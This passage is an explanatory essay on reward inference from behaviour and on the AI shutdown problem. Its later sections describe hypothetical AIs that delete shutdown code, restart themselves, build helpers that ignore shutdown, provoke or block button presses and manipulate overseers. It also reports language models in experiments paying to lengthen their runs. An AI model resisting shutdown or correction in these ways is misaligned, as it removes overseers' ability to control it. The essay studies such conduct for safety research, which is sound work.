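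Most researchers who infer rewards assume a particular planner and ask how much of the reward function the behaviour then determines.

### Counting the unknowns

The usual assumption is that the planner is noisily rational. It picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where λ measures how noisy the choices are. Q is the action's long-run value, which is its immediate reward plus all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

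Under this assumption Maria can no longer be anti-rational, indifferent or tempted, but her reward function is still not fully determined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why by counting. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, there are |S||A| unknown rewards. The observer sees how often the person takes each action in each state, but the frequencies in a state add up to 1, so they provide only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. That leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one for each state. For example, a problem with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 unknown rewards but only 400 independent observed numbers. Watching for longer makes the observed numbers more accurate but does not add more of them.

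Cao and colleagues also give a formula for every reward function that fits:

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and E is an average over the states that might come next. The function v gives the long-run value of being in each state. The observer may choose v freely, and each choice yields exactly one reward function that produces the observed behaviour. Any two of these reward functions therefore differ by a potential Φ, which is one number per state:

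R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

This change, called potential shaping, adds the same amount, Φ(s), to the long-run value of every action in state s, so behaviour stays the same.

Suppose Maria stays at home nine times out of ten, and when she is at the gym she leaves nine times out of ten. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, both of these reward functions produce exactly that behaviour:

| State and action | How often | Dislikes choosing the gym | Dislikes being at the gym |
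|---|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| At home, go to the gym | 10% | −2.20 | 0 |
| At the gym, stay | 10% | −2.20 | −2.44 |
| At the gym, go home | 90% | 0 | −2.44 |

They differ by a potential of 0 for home and −2.44 for the gym. An AI that only had to predict Maria's usual evenings could use either. But suppose the gym closes for repairs, so that setting off for it just brings her home again. If she dislikes choosing the gym, she still stays in nine times out of ten, but if she dislikes being there, she no longer has a reason to prefer either action and sets off half the time.

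### A second environment

We could identify the potential by watching Maria while the gym is closed. Both actions then lead home, so the ratio in which she chooses them depends only on their immediate rewards, and each ratio corresponds to a different potential. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward, which never affects behaviour. The environments may differ in where actions lead or in the discount factor. Together they give |S||A| equations for 2|S| unknown state values, which is enough equations if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

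The environments also have to differ enough. If the gym had only a 1% chance of being closed, Maria would behave almost as before, and small errors in measuring her behaviour would cause large errors in the inferred rewards. Designers can instead watch two people in different environments, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses, but then they have to assume that both people want the same things.

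Another way to fill the gap is to restrict the reward function, which drops the third premise as well. If Maria cares only about where she is, only the last column of the table fits, apart from added constants. Her behaviour could contradict this assumption. Home and the gym offer her the same choice of where to be next, so she should choose home equally often from both. If she usually skips the gym but tends to stay once there, she must care about something else, perhaps the journey.

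Noisy rationality itself is harder to test. It can't fail in a single environment, because the formula gives a reward function for any behaviour in which every action sometimes occurs. Testing it takes at least two environments, since there may be no reward function that fits both. But passing this test would not show that Maria pursues what she wants. Reversing both her planner and her reward function would leave her behaviour unchanged in every environment, so observers have to add the assumption that people tend to move towards what they want. This assumption is a value judgement of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

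### The same result in economics

Econometricians reached the same result independently. Their dynamic discrete choice models infer what people want from a series of decisions, for example to predict how Danes would respond to a cut in the tax on new cars. John Rust showed in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, that behaviour alone does not determine the rewards in these models. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving that potentials are essentially the only ambiguity in the rewards. Kang also proves that the economists' model is equivalent to the noisily rational model.

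But the two fields explain the noise differently. In the economists' account, Maria always does what she likes best at the time, but her moods vary in ways the observer cannot see. In the machine-learning account that Kang compares with it, she gets a bonus for varying her behaviour. No amount of data can distinguish these two accounts. Some other methods treat rarer choices as mistakes. An AI that helps Maria should respect her one evening in ten at the gym if it reflects a mood, and perhaps talk her out of it if it is a mistake.

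Economists often fill the |S| gaps by fixing the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in each state. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, the anchor is giving up on the story, which has a reward of 0.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, while *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the same assumption "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair. Any anchor fits any behaviour in the original environment, so the data cannot show that an anchor is wrong. But suppose a designer gives a reward of 0 to whichever action leaves Maria at home, which selects the reward function in which she dislikes choosing the gym. If she actually dislikes being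 at the gym, the designer will predict that she stays home 90% of the time when it is closed, but the true figure will be 50%. Evidence for an anchor has to come from outside the behaviour, as the price of an engine does.

Some predictions don't depend on the anchor. Suppose somebody pays Maria for each gym visit, and we know how much the money is worth to her. Adding the payment to both reward functions doesn't change the potential by which they differ, so they predict the same response. Their predictions differ only for changes in where her actions lead or in how heavily she discounts the future.

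Economists also do the opposite, assuming the reward to learn about the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2025 study of professional tennis players. The study assumed that servers want to win the game and used where they aimed to infer what they believed about their chances.

### Harmless and harmful mistakes

A designer's model of a person will be wrong in some respects, and the formula shows which errors matter. Getting the overall noise level λ wrong is mostly harmless, because doubling λ doubles every inferred reward and the AI would still make the same trade-offs on Maria's behalf. The error would matter only when the AI weighs her wishes against someone else's.

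A small error in the discount factor can distort the inferred values much more. Suppose the designer knows that a gym session costs Maria 3 units of effort tonight, and wants to infer how much she values the health benefit that arrives 100 evenings later. She goes one evening in ten, so with λ = 1 the discounted benefit must be 3 − ln 9, or about 0.8. If her discount factor is 0.99, the undiscounted benefit is 0.8 divided by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.2, which is less than the effort. If it is 0.9, the benefit is about 30,000. An AI that used 0.99 when 0.9 was correct would conclude that exercise isn't worth the effort to her, although she values the benefit about 10,000 times as much as the effort.

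Cao and colleagues point out that many existing methods tacitly assume that a person does not look ahead at all. Such a method would choose the reward function in which Maria dislikes choosing the gym, even though there is no evidence against the other one.

Errors of this kind matter most when the environment changes. In a 2018 experiment, researchers trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk by imitation and then disabled two of its legs. One method failed completely because the reward it had learned partly reflected how the original body worked. Another method had learned the reward and a potential separately, and with that reward the ant developed a new crawling gait. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the second method has a guarantee only if rewards depend on the state alone and the effects of actions are deterministic.

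### Raters who overlook things

Developers of language models mostly learn what people want by asking raters which of two answers is better. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the log odds of preferring one answer equal the difference in reward, so an even split implies that the two answers are about equally good. But raters also split evenly when one answer is much worse in a way that is hard to notice.

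Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds this possibility to the model:

log odds = η + βΔ

Δ is the difference raters would see if they considered everything relevant. The multiplier β represents how much attention they give the comparison, and η covers habits such as favouring the first answer or the more familiar format.

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no such habits, ignoring attention is harmless, because β only rescales the rewards, as λ does. If attention varies, ignoring it can cause serious errors. Suppose the true rewards of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are easy to spot next to B but hard to spot next to A. Most raters prefer the better answer in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model still ranks B above A because B beats C by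 such a wide margin.

Xing's Proposition 3 shows that no method could fix this using the same choices. If η may take any value for each pair, every set of rewards fits the data. Even if η is always 0, any rewards that rank each pair as the majority does will fit, whatever the size of the gaps between them. The proof is as simple as the one for planners, since one can choose the rewards first and then set η or β to make them fit.

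The choices can still reveal that something is wrong. If log odds are differences in reward, they must add up to 0 around any loop, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. In the example they add up to 2. Xing applied this check to 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people judge anonymous answers. Nonzero sums around loops accounted for 4.2% of the pattern in the log odds. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. So no single score per model can explain the votes exactly, although the misfit is small.

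Loops can also arise because raters have different tastes, so a loop alone does not show that limited attention is to blame. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study such loops in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. For example, raters may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one, and no set of scores can reproduce all three results. A more detailed description of the answers lets the reward model tell more of them apart, which reduces one source of error, but it also exposes more loops.

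To measure attention, designers need evidence beyond people's choices. Xing analyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. Response times therefore contained some information about the size of that difference, while a single choice contained almost none.

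The researchers could check this because they had set the angles themselves. Nobody can set the true difference between two pieces of advice, so designers would have to assume that a slow reply means the same thing for advice as it did for angles. They would also have to make a value judgement about what raters ought to take into account, because Δ depends on it.

### People who are still finding out what they like

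Methods for inferring rewards usually assume that the person being observed already knows what is good for her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and study an observer who watches somebody learn. They consider two kinds of learner.

A no-regret learner may choose badly at first, but her average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks to zero. Suppose Maria tries several gym classes and settles on yoga. An observer who always predicts that she will repeat her last choice does almost as well as she does, but can learn hardly anything about how much she values the other classes. The proof uses two situations that the observer can't tell apart. Maria picks yoga every time in both, but she may love yoga and get nothing from the rest, or she may like all the classes equally. She has no regret in either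 case, so an AI that has to suggest a replacement when yoga is cancelled can't tell whether the cancellation matters to her.

The second kind of learner gradually becomes noisily rational. She keeps choosing every class occasionally, and she chooses the ones she likes more often. An observer can work out all the values by counting her choices, with an average error that shrinks to zero if she learns fast enough. Her mistakes are informative, so she reveals more than a person who stops making them. In problems with several states, the method also fixes the sum of the action values in each state, which supplies the |S| numbers that behaviour does not determine.

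Observers cannot test the no-regret assumption from behaviour alone, because regret depends on the unknown rewards. Researchers could test it in an experiment where they set the payoffs. Observers can check whether a learner's choices settle into stable proportions, but not whether those proportions reflect what she values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the second model is also unrealistic about human limits, since a perfectly noisily rational person would have to estimate every value exactly.

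### Agents whose goal is known

Knowing what an AI wants is not enough to predict how it will behave in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who sees an AI's decisions, their results and how well each result serves the AI's goal. The paper assumes that the AI makes the decisions it expects to serve that goal best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it has been observed.

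In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Two patients in five have good blood pressure. The first treatment works for half of these patients, and the second works for all of them. The AI then moves to a clinic where every patient takes a drug that guarantees good blood pressure. The data do not show how the other three-fifths of patients would respond to either treatment once they took the drug. If only the first treatment worked for them, the first would succeed in 80% of all patients and the second in 40%. If only the second worked for them, the second would succeed in all patients and the first in 20%. The AI might believe either possibility, so an observer can't predict its choice.

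Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In this example, the observer can rule out the first treatment only if the other treatment's known advantage is larger than the share of patients without data. The advantage is 20% of all patients and the share without data is 60%, so the observer cannot rule it out, but could if that share were 10%. Observations from more environments narrow the possibilities. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

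Some of these assumptions can be tested. An observer who can see how well each result serves the goal can check whether the AI's usual decisions are the best available. To learn what the AI believes about untested patients, the observer would have to test it in the new situation or look inside it. The AI may also pursue something that only resembles the goal the observer has in mind. Bellot and colleagues conclude that without an assumption about how closely the two are related, the AI's behaviour again rules out nothing.

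### Solving the problem or renaming it

An added assumption makes values inferable again if people can establish it without already knowing those values. The price of an engine, the angles of the bars and what happens when the gym closes all meet this condition. Xing's attention multiplier does not meet it by itself, because the choices depend only on the product of attention and the difference in reward. Until somebody measures attention separately, a designer who attributes a weak preference to inattention has replaced one unknown with another.

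The number of facts an assumption requires also matters. Anchors require one known reward for each state. A bus company can supply them all with a single price, because a new engine costs the same however far the bus has travelled, but a person's life has no single figure that applies in every state. When each state has only two actions, as in Maria's case, the designer would have to specify half of all the rewards by hand.

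Value judgements can't be tested in this way, but some are much less controversial than others. Few people would object to assuming that Maria tends to move towards what she wants. Noisy rationality is a stronger assumption, though it may be close enough to the truth for choosing a route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that Google Maps inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million trips and that its recommendations improved by 16–24% on a measure of route quality. But a designer who makes the same assumption about Maria has already decided that her nine evenings in front of the television are not mistakes, which is the point in dispute.

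## Patches that move a difficulty instead of removing it

A patch can remove one failure but leave a similar one. *Patch resistance*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, calls a difficulty patch-resistant if the speaker expects most simple fixes to recreate it somewhere else. Such a difficulty may still have a solution. One of the article's main examples is an AI that has to accept shutdown. Researchers have since studied that example, starting with simple patches and moving on to theorems and experiments.

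### Two patches for a shutdown button

In Arbital's story, the programmers and the AI take turns:

1. The programmers write a shutdown function into the AI's code. The AI can modify itself, and it will achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, so it deletes the function.
2. The programmers subtract a million points from the AI's score if it deletes or disables the function. The AI now lets the shutdown happen, but first writes another function that restarts it afterwards.
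3. The programmers subtract a million points if the AI operates after a shutdown. The AI builds a helper, a separate system that pursues the same goal while the AI itself is off.

Suppose that deleting the code is worth 100 points to the AI, restarting 99, building a helper 98 and accepting shutdown 10. A penalty on deletion makes restarting the best plan, and a penalty on restarting makes building the helper the best plan. The two patches lower the AI's best available score by two points and bring it no closer to accepting shutdown. Larger penalties would not help, because each penalty affects only the plans it covers, and one above 90 points already makes any of those plans worse than accepting shutdown. The programmers have to find every plan worth more than 10 points. If there were one such plan at each whole number from 11 to 100, the AI would avoid shutdown until they had patched all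 90.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives this mechanism its name. The best remaining plan tends to resemble the forbidden one because similar plans usually work for similar reasons. The article lists three preconditions: the AI searches for whatever best serves its goal, there are too many possible plans for anyone to list the dangerous ones, and the designers cannot define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition. If designers forbid a program from playing in the centre, they can check that none of the other eight squares is equivalent, so patching can fully solve the problem in a setting that simple.

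A patch may also seem to work for a while. In another of Arbital's stories, an AI that maximises human happiness starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, and the AI goes back to telling jokes and taking out the garbage until it becomes a little more capable and thinks of cocaine. An AI that knows only three ways to avoid shutdown will accept it once all three are patched, but a more capable version will resist again if it finds a fourth way that scores higher than accepting shutdown. Good behaviour after a patch doesn't show whether no such plans remain or the AI just hasn't found the next one.

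Something similar happened with Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The tournament's directors made swapping slower from 1982, but Lenat reported that the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. One was to have a damaged ship sink itself so it wouldn't slow down the fleet.

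### Incentives and complicated values

Arbital traces most alleged cases of patch-resistance to one of two sources. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate steps, such as staying active, help with almost any goal. The shutdown story illustrates this. The other is the complexity of human values. Suppose designers reward an AI for making people smile, and it proposes to hold their lips up with metal pins. If the designers instead reward the brain states that normally go with smiling, it proposes heroin. If they then exclude drugs, it proposes genetic changes that make the brain produce its own opiates.

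In the smiling story, the AI pursues the target its designers gave it, but the target is wrong. Nothing in the story gives the AI a reason to work against them. Each new definition is still much simpler than what the designers mean by a good life, so its highest-scoring outcome is unlikely to be one they would like. To fix this, they would have to supply more information about their values, whereas in the shutdown story they could remove whatever gives the AI an incentive to stay active.

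The shutdown problem has two sources. The AI gains something by staying active, so its designers need to penalize resistance to shutdown. They also can't define resistance exactly, so a single penalty doesn't cover every plan. Elliott Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that the definition depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an AI that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not.

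Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue for removing an AI's incentive to deceive people, even if a penalty for deception seems to have no loopholes. They compare adding the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. An AI with the penalty still has a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition of deception misses. They consider any program that runs such a search dangerous, even if its programmers expect the search to fail.

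In the discussion under Arbital's article, Christiano goes further and reads the whole argument as a reason to reject designs in which an AI pursues an explicit, directly defined goal, with or without penalties. He expects reasonable people to explore other designs, so he doesn't expect this particular problem to arise. The reply suggests that the real disagreement is about whether advanced AI systems will choose the highest-scoring option from a rich set of possibilities. If they will, the mechanism applies whatever their designers call the score.

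Patch-resistance sometimes ends when somebody finds a better way to represent the problem. Early AI researchers tried to write logical rules for burglar alarms: an alarm indicates a burglar, an earthquake sets off the alarm, and an alarm during an earthquake does not indicate a burglar. According to Arbital, this approach produced endless special cases. A Bayes net represents the burglar and the earthquake as two possible causes of the alarm, and all three conclusions then follow from ordinary probability.

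### Four tests

Designers who are about to add another patch can ask four questions:

1. Does one recipe produce a counterexample to every patched version? Against the shutdown penalties, the recipe is to take the plan that the newest penalty forbids and change only the detail that the penalty mentions.
2. Does the patch name the bad case or its cause? "Do not restart" names a case. The cause is that the AI gains up to 90 points by avoiding shutdown.
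3. Does the new failure depend on the same false assumption as the old one? Each shutdown penalty assumes that an AI will accept shutdown once it loses one way of avoiding it.
4. Does the patch need something as hard to obtain as a solution to the original problem? A penalty on "anything people would count as resisting" covers every plan. But to apply it, the AI would need a good grasp of what people want, and designers want a shutdown button largely because they can't be sure of giving it one.

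A patch that rules out only one counterexample may be adequate if that counterexample is an isolated bug. A working recipe for generating counterexamples is stronger evidence that patches are moving the difficulty instead of removing it, because the recipe can also defeat patches nobody has proposed yet. But designers need to know why the recipe works before they can rely on it. Philosophy has an unusually clear example of such a recipe.

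### A recipe against definitions of knowledge

Many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described cases in which somebody has a justified true belief but is right only by luck, so that most people would deny that it is knowledge. Philosophers spent the next thirty years strengthening the definition of justification or adding further conditions, and others kept finding new cases. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, gives a procedure for producing them:

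1. Start with a belief that meets every condition for knowledge except truth, and that is false through bad luck.
2. Add a piece of good luck that makes the belief true and has no connection with the person's reasons for holding it.

In the first step, Mary looks into her living room in dim light, sees a man in her husband's usual chair, and concludes that her husband is in the room. Her eyesight is good enough for this and she is almost always right, but today the man is her husband's brother, who she thinks is in Australia. The second step places her husband on the other side of the room, where she can't see him. Her belief is now true and just as well justified, but she doesn't know that her husband is there.

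The recipe assumes only that justification is closely linked to truth but does not guarantee it. Some justified beliefs are therefore false, so the first step always has a false one to start from.

One popular patch required knowledge to survive any further evidence the person might come across. Mary's belief would not survive a closer look at the man in the chair. Zagzebski replies that the strong form of this condition rules out every false belief, because there is always some evidence against a false belief. The condition then guarantees truth, which contradicts the assumption. Under a weaker form, the recipe still produces a counterexample. A doctor diagnoses a virus from a patient's symptoms and very high antibody levels. All her evidence is correct, and she has no access to evidence against the diagnosis. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an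 old infection, so her belief is false even though it meets the weaker condition. If the patient has also caught the diagnosed virus, but so recently that it has had no effect yet, the diagnosis is true only by luck.

The assumption also suggests three ways out. Philosophers can require justification to guarantee truth, which few accept. They can loosen the link between justification and truth so much that lucky true beliefs count as knowledge. Or they can keep the assumption and add a clause about luck to the definition, which would exclude the known cases. But someone would then have to explain what counts as luck, so the clause may fail the fourth test.

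*Gettier Cases and Gettier-Style Epistemic Luck* (2015) argues that Zagzebski's recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing Gettier cases. Her conclusion still stands if some Gettier cases arise in another way, because one working recipe is enough to defeat a definition. But if the recipe sometimes yields cases that aren't counterexamples, a definition might survive it.

### Making the AI indifferent

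The recipe works against the shutdown penalties because the AI gains by avoiding shutdown, so designers can try to remove that gain. Soares and colleagues say success would require an AI that shuts down when somebody presses the button, neither prevents nor causes a press, builds only helpers that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its work.

Suppose designers award the AI points for shutting down when people press a button. Ordinary work is worth 100 points, and people press the button half the time if the AI leaves it alone. The AI can block the button, which makes a press impossible, or provoke people by doing something alarming, which raises the chance of a press to 90%. Either action reduces the value of the work by 5 points. The table gives the AI's expected score.

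| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 95 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 95 | 189.5 |

If the AI gets too few points when the button is pressed, it blocks the button, and if it gets too many, it provokes people into pressing it. It leaves the button alone only if the award is between 90 and about 101. If blocking and provoking each lose the AI 1 point instead of 5, that range shrinks to between 98 and about 100. No fixed award stays right for long, because the value of ordinary work changes with the AI's situation.

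A technique called utility indifference adjusts the award automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduces it with a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. The AI could respond by taking control of the detonator, so Armstrong looks for a way to make it indifferent. In Soares and colleagues' version, the AI takes an action a, sees whether anybody presses the button, and then acts again. Its utility U combines a function U_N for normal work with a function U_S for shutting down:

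U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here E is an average over the outcomes the AI expects. The correction f(a) is the number of points the AI would have expected without a press, minus the number it expects from shutting down. If work is worth 100 points and shutting down is worth 10, f(a) is 90. If the AI wins a lottery and its work becomes worth 1,000 points, f(a) rises to 990.

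Soares and colleagues prove that this AI shuts down after a press, and that it will not give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely. In the example, leaving the button alone is worth 100 points, while blocking or provoking a press is worth 95. This design is much better than a penalty because the AI no longer gains from deleting, restarting or building helpers. But it fails in two other ways.

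The AI is indifferent to whether its helpers obey shutdown commands. Suppose it is writing software to control construction machinery, and making the machines stop after a press would lose it 0.01 points of work. If the machines kept going, the shutdown would score 1,000 points lower on U_S, but f(a) would rise by enough to cancel the loss. The AI therefore keeps the 0.01 points and writes software that doesn't stop the machines. Arbital's sequence also ended with helpers that carry on, but it assumed the AI gained from building one, whereas here the AI only lacks a reason to prevent one.

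The AI also has a reason to press its own button after bad news. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. Its expected utility without a press is then 10, and f(a) makes a press worth 10 too, so it builds the arm. An AI that could not reach the button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it got bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

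Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix the problem with bad news. They consider the problem with helpers harder, because compensating the AI for a worse shutdown is central to the technique. Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with helpers but makes the AI act as if it had false beliefs, so it accepts bad bets. Soares and colleagues suspect that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would meet all their requirements, but they do not prove it.

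### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves results about a wider class of agents, including many that do not maximise any utility function. An agent in this class has preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over its possible "lives". Each theorem covers one step from ordinary competence to tampering with the button:

- **Acting.** An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will reliably try to cause it. This assumes that tampering changes only the chance of a press.
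- **Preferring.** If an agent has no preference between two lotteries, then anything it prefers to one of them it also prefers to the other, and anything worse than one is worse than the other.
- **Paying.** A patient agent will in some cases accept a loss now to prevent or cause a press later. The more patient it is, the more it will give up.

To illustrate the theorem about preferring, Thornley describes an agent that discovers facts. It may live a short or a long life and discover between 0 and 5 facts, and among lives of equal length it prefers those with more facts. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Suppose the agent has no preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2. It must then prefer a long life with 3 facts to the short life. So for each short life, the agent can lack a preference with respect to at most one long life, which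 means it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. By the theorem about acting, it will often try to influence the button.

For the theorem about sacrifice, suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and regards an extra step with no discoveries as no better than shutdown. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

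A designer can avoid the theorems' conclusions only by building an agent that violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. The table lists these conditions with Thornley's assessment of each.

| Condition | Theorems that use it | What dropping it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| A preference between two options does not depend on what else is available | All three | Utility indifference does this, with the failures described above |
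| Preferences are transitive: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z prefers X to Z | All three | Hard to see how it would help |
| Preferences are complete: the agent prefers one option or is exactly indifferent | Preferring, paying | Thornley's own proposal |
| The agent thinks at least one step ahead | Acting | An agent of little use |
| The agent prefers a higher chance of what it prefers | Acting | An agent that cannot handle uncertainty sensibly |
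| Moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it | Acting | Hard to see how it would help |
| The agent does not mind having tampered with the button | Acting | Training an aversion to tampering |
| Only its achievements at each step and the time of shutdown matter to it | Paying | Training an aversion to tampering |
| The agent is patient | Paying | A less useful agent |

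Training an agent to be averse to tampering with its shutdown button has the same problem as other patches. If designers lowered the agent's reward each time it blocked a person's way to the button, it might still learn to use misleading arguments, a decoy button, or copies of itself that do not respond to the button. Designers could train against each of these too, but they would not know whether the agent had learned a general aversion or a list of specific ones. Thornley adds that even a general aversion might be too weak to stop the agent from tampering when it has an unusually good opportunity.

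### Dropping completeness

Thornley therefore suggests training agents to have incomplete preferences. Such an agent would prefer some lives to others of the same length but have no preference between lives of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".

People's preferences can have similar gaps. You may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No assignment of numbers to the three flavours can represent this, because pistachio would have to equal both kinds of mint. Under Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

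Together with some other conditions, POST implies that the agent ignores how likely each lifespan is. It acts as you might if you were certain that nothing you did could affect when you died. Suppose an agent has an even chance of a short life worth 10 points and a long life worth 100, and can spend 1 point to raise the chance of the long life to 90%. An ordinary agent spends the point because doing so raises its average from 55 to 90. An agent that ignores the chances doesn't spend it, because doing so would lower the value of the short life from 10 to 9 and of the long life from 100 to 99.

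By the tests above, this is more than another patch. It addresses the gain from staying active, and the recipe that defeated the penalties no longer works when a plan's only advantage is extra time. But a helper could be worth building however long the agent stays active. A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent won't build one, but gives two reasons for hope: exact copies of the agent would also satisfy POST, and an agent that satisfies POST would not sacrifice anything to hide its helpers from people.

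Another objection is that a trader can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades that leaves the agent paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid being exploited by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but an engineer only needs it to be possible.

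To train agents this way, researchers have them repeat the same task and give them less reward each time they choose a lifespan they have chosen before. The agents can't observe or remember their earlier choices, so they do best by choosing a lifespan at random. In 2025, Thornley and colleagues reported that this worked for very simple agents. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on neural networks that collect coins in a small grid and on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen gave the longer of two lifespans a probability of 99.5%, and Llama gave it 79%. After training, both were close to 50% on new kinds of task, and among options with the same lifespan they almost always chose the better one.

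Cullen and colleagues also tested the language models in a situation absent from their training, where they could pay to make a longer life more likely. The average probability of paying fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of questions on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less for each model. This is encouraging, but 30% is still well above zero. Llama also became less likely to influence its shutdown when doing so would have improved its score for every lifespan, which the theory does not call for. Both models are small, and they chose from labelled options rather than carrying out long tasks in which they might discover ways to resist.

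### What the critics say

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that neutrality about lifespan makes agents forgo large gains. In one of his examples, an agent in a grid has two steps before shutdown and can press a button for three more. Even if the extra steps would let it collect a thousand coins instead of one, a neutral agent presses the button only half the time. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. They acknowledge this and plan further experiments. Thornley replies that agents can still be useful when they ignore the chances of different lifespans. If every option leaves some chance of each lifespan, as most real choices probably do, the agent can rank the options without choosing at random. But it would still refuse to give anything up for extra time,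 even when its users would want it to.

Thorstad also questions whether the theorem about acting describes the situation that matters. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement, but drops it when asked. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an AI that respects people's wishes would mind having ignored it. Thornley's proof does not rule out such an AI, because the AI would either have different preferences after the request or violate the condition that it not mind having tampered. Thornley intends POST as a safeguard in case training fails to produce an AI that cares about harm and people's wishes. Thorstad replies that people who expect a catastrophe still have to show that an AI would care so little.

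*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving shutdown instructions infinitely more weight than any other task. No reward for finishing a task could then outweigh an instruction to stop, which deals with Thornley's worry about a weak aversion. Designers would still have to define what counts as evading shutdown, because even an infinite penalty applies only to the plans that the definition covers. Soares and colleagues had already warned that an AI told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

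### When patches generalise

In all these arguments, a patch is a rule that covers only what it mentions, but an AI that learns from examples might learn what several patches have in common. Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners tell it not to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one, then a red one. Instead of adding colours one by one, they could treat the patches as examples and have the robot infer the rule behind them. Armstrong hopes that a varied enough set of patches would lead to quite different rules, such as not imprisoning small children. The danger is that the AI would learn to manipulate the people who supply the patches.

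Learning of this kind works best if the intended rule is simpler than the alternatives. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But if people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than the rule they intended, much as ARC's human simulator may be simpler than honest translation.

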